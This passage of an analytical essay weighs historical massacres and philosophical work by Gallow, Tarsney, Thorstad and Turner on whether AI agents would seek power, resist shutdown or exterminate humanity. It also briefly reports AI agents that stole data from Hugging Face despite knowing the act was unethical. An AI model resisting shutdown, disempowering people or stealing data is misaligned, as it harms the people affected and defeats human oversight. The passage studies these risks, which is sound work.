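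Genghis Khan's armies usually offered cities a chance to surrender and massacred people in many of those that resisted or rebelled. They often spared the craftsmen, and the terror helped persuade other cities to surrender. His treatment of the Tatars, a rival people of the steppe, in 1202 came closer to extermination. According to the *Secret History of the Mongols*, he had every Tatar male taller than a cart's linchpin killed, and his followers divided up the rest as slaves. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a leader kills only the people he expects to fight him. But the *Secret History* also presents the killing as revenge, since Tatars had poisoned his father.

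Tasmania is a poor example of killing without contempt. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when British colonists arrived in 1803. In the 1820s and early 1830s, colonists killed hundreds of them, and Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists. The settlers had reason to be afraid, but they also wanted the land, and many regarded its owners as savages. Some called openly for extermination. The government aimed to remove the Aboriginal people, and in 1830 the British colonial secretary warned that their extinction would leave an "indelible stain" on the government's character. Officials sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of disease. The Aboriginal community survives today through other descendants. Historians still dispute whether what happened was genocide.

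None of these cases shows leaders trying to kill every member of a group for security alone. This supports the objection. But the record is biased, because historians cannot count small peoples whose neighbors destroyed them before anyone wrote about them.

### What human restraint is evidence of

Leaders may have spared weaker groups for reasons that would not apply to an indifferent AI, such as pity, a lack of willing killers or fear of retaliation.

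Conquerors also live off the people they conquer. Around 1230, according to the official history of China's Yuan dynasty, a Mongol courtier proposed emptying northern China of its people and turning the farmland into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khan Ögedei, argued for sparing them because they could pay 500,000 ounces of silver a year in taxes, as well as silk and grain. Ögedei let him try collecting the taxes. The story comes from a flattering biography, and the proposal may never have been serious.

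Bayes's rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, shows why these restraints matter. Consider the claim that a powerful agent will usually exterminate a weaker group if it fears the group and does not care about its members. Suppose that someone thinks this claim is 50% likely to be true, and then learns that a powerful human group spared a weaker one it feared. If human restraints are strong, this outcome was likely even if the claim is true. With invented probabilities of 0.80 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false, the new belief is

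0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

The belief falls only from 50% to 46%. If human restraints are weak, the claim should apply to people almost as well as to an AI, so it would be surprising for people to spare the group. Replacing 0.80 with 0.20 to reflect this lowers the belief to 17%.

The objection rests on many cases, however, and ten independent cases with the first set of probabilities would lower the belief to about 15%. But the cases are not independent, because the same motives, pity and the need for taxpayers, probably restrained many of the rulers. Once we know that these motives restrained one empire, we learn little about an indifferent AI from finding that they restrained another.

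If every group's survival can be credited to some human restraint, no historical case could count against this defense. To be testable, it has to imply that extermination becomes more common as the restraints weaken. It would lose support if colonists who wanted only land killed no more often than colonists who also needed local workers. A ruler who spared a group he feared would be stronger evidence against it if he cared nothing for its members, had obedient killers, expected no retaliation and had no other good way to protect himself.

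People feel little pity for pests, but even then the decision whether to exterminate them depends on the alternatives, as the different plans for screwworms and malaria mosquitoes show.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

Philosophers have also asked whether instrumental convergence follows from rational choice. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He points out that something useful to have may not be worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because he values his time more. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

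Gallow represents ignorance about Sia by drawing her desires at random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to please her, that she is as likely to value an outcome above the average as below it, and that her attitude to one outcome is independent of her attitude to others. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. When she has more than two options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

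In a series of decisions, Gallow also finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, and how much she likes each prize is drawn from the same random distribution. The first prize has only a 10% chance of being her favorite, so she will probably wait. Gallow also finds that Sia would often protect her current desires from change, because a future self with different desires might choose something she does not want. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

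Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or power. A preference for having more choices later can even lead Sia to risk her life. In one of his examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which gives her another decision if she survives. She is more likely to play. He also stresses that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion may choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

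These results are less reassuring than they may sound, because the danger depends heavily on how one divides up Sia's options. If she could only exterminate people or spare them, Gallow's assumptions would give extermination a 50% chance. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance, and with ten, that minimum falls to about 0.2%.

The assumption that Sia's desires are independent is also doubtful. An agent that liked a world with a million paperclips would probably like one with a million and one. Gallow treats paperclips gained through conquest and paperclips gained through trade as separate outcomes, and assumes that how much Sia likes one is unrelated to how much she likes the other. Resources are useful because they help an agent reach similar results by many routes, and this assumption removes much of that advantage. In an online reply to critics, Gallow asked which distribution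 of desires they would use instead. The question is fair, but developers do not choose an AI's desires at random, so no such distribution can settle what a trained AI would want. Gallow concludes that the question needs more empirical work.

### When power is worth pursuing

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices gain some options and lose others. An agent that is happy with almost anything wants to avoid the few worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make the few best ones more likely. We can't always predict which position either agent would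 choose without knowing something about its goals.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have no reason to prefer another position. Tarsney argues that the instrumental convergence thesis therefore predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world like ours, where even the strongest cannot hope for such power and seeking it is risky. If he is right, the thesis predicts little about most of human history, so the rarity of extermination is weak evidence against it.

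But an agent can seek power without killing anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends so deferential that each could get any pizza topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without having to disempower the others. People who want different things would not be so deferential, but an AI could still disarm them instead of killing them.

### Thorstad's case against power-seeking theorems

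Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that predictions of catastrophe depend on a much stronger claim than that power is useful. The claim must be that many kinds of agents would pursue power, or something like it, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity if they succeeded. He could use more money, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek power over the whole world, partly because most find the idea unappealing.

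The earlier reply also applies to this argument, because Thorstad holds back out of scruples that an indifferent AI wouldn't have. But he is right that someone has to show that real AIs would be that indifferent to people.

He also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms, each with several states it can move between. If the rewards for all these states are swapped around in different ways, the best reward will be in a room more often than at shutdown, because shutdown is only one state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents would generally resist shutdown, and conjecture that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

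Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown is different from trying to disempower humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay, so the danger would be easy to prevent. If an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland is another form of shutdown, we can't predict much about its behavior from the number of states.

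Thorstad's last objection is probably the most serious. Swapping an agent's rewards does not show that it could easily have had those other rewards. Thorstad rates helping an old woman cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. The theorem does not model training, so it does not show which values an AI is likely to end up with.

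Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training because language models seem to understand morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster, it said no. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an AI would do when acting by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was unethical and took part anyway. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that nobody should assume an AI would lack either. The attack suggests that an AI can understand morality without being motivated enough by it to refrain from stealing data.

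### Whether human history is a fair comparison

Human leaders share traits that an AI might lack. They grow old, depend on followers and can be killed by a bodyguard. They also belong to a species that evolved in groups whose members needed one another. An AI that could copy itself and run its own factories might not need anyone else to survive.

An AI could also be less single-minded than a tyrant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios based on instrumental convergence tend to imagine an agent with one goal that determines all its other aims. An AI with several competing aims might not pursue any of them as far as extermination. But human governments also have competing aims, and some have still committed genocide.

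Chimpanzees have no ideology, but they also kill members of neighboring groups. Between 1974 and 1978, males of one community at Gombe in Tanzania killed the males of a smaller neighboring group one after another and took over its range. A 2014 study of 18 chimpanzee communities by Michael Wilson and colleagues found that attackers typically outnumbered their victims by about eight to one. Chimpanzees seem to kill mainly when it is safe, which supports the claim that killing is more likely when attackers risk little. However, the attackers may have felt something like hatred. At Gombe, some young females from the smaller group also survived and joined the victors.

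An AI trained on human writing might share some human restraint, which would make human history more relevant to it than to a hypothetical AI with no regard for people. The behavior of AI systems would be the best evidence, but the record of that behavior covers only a few years, and none of those systems could have kept running for long without people to maintain their computers.
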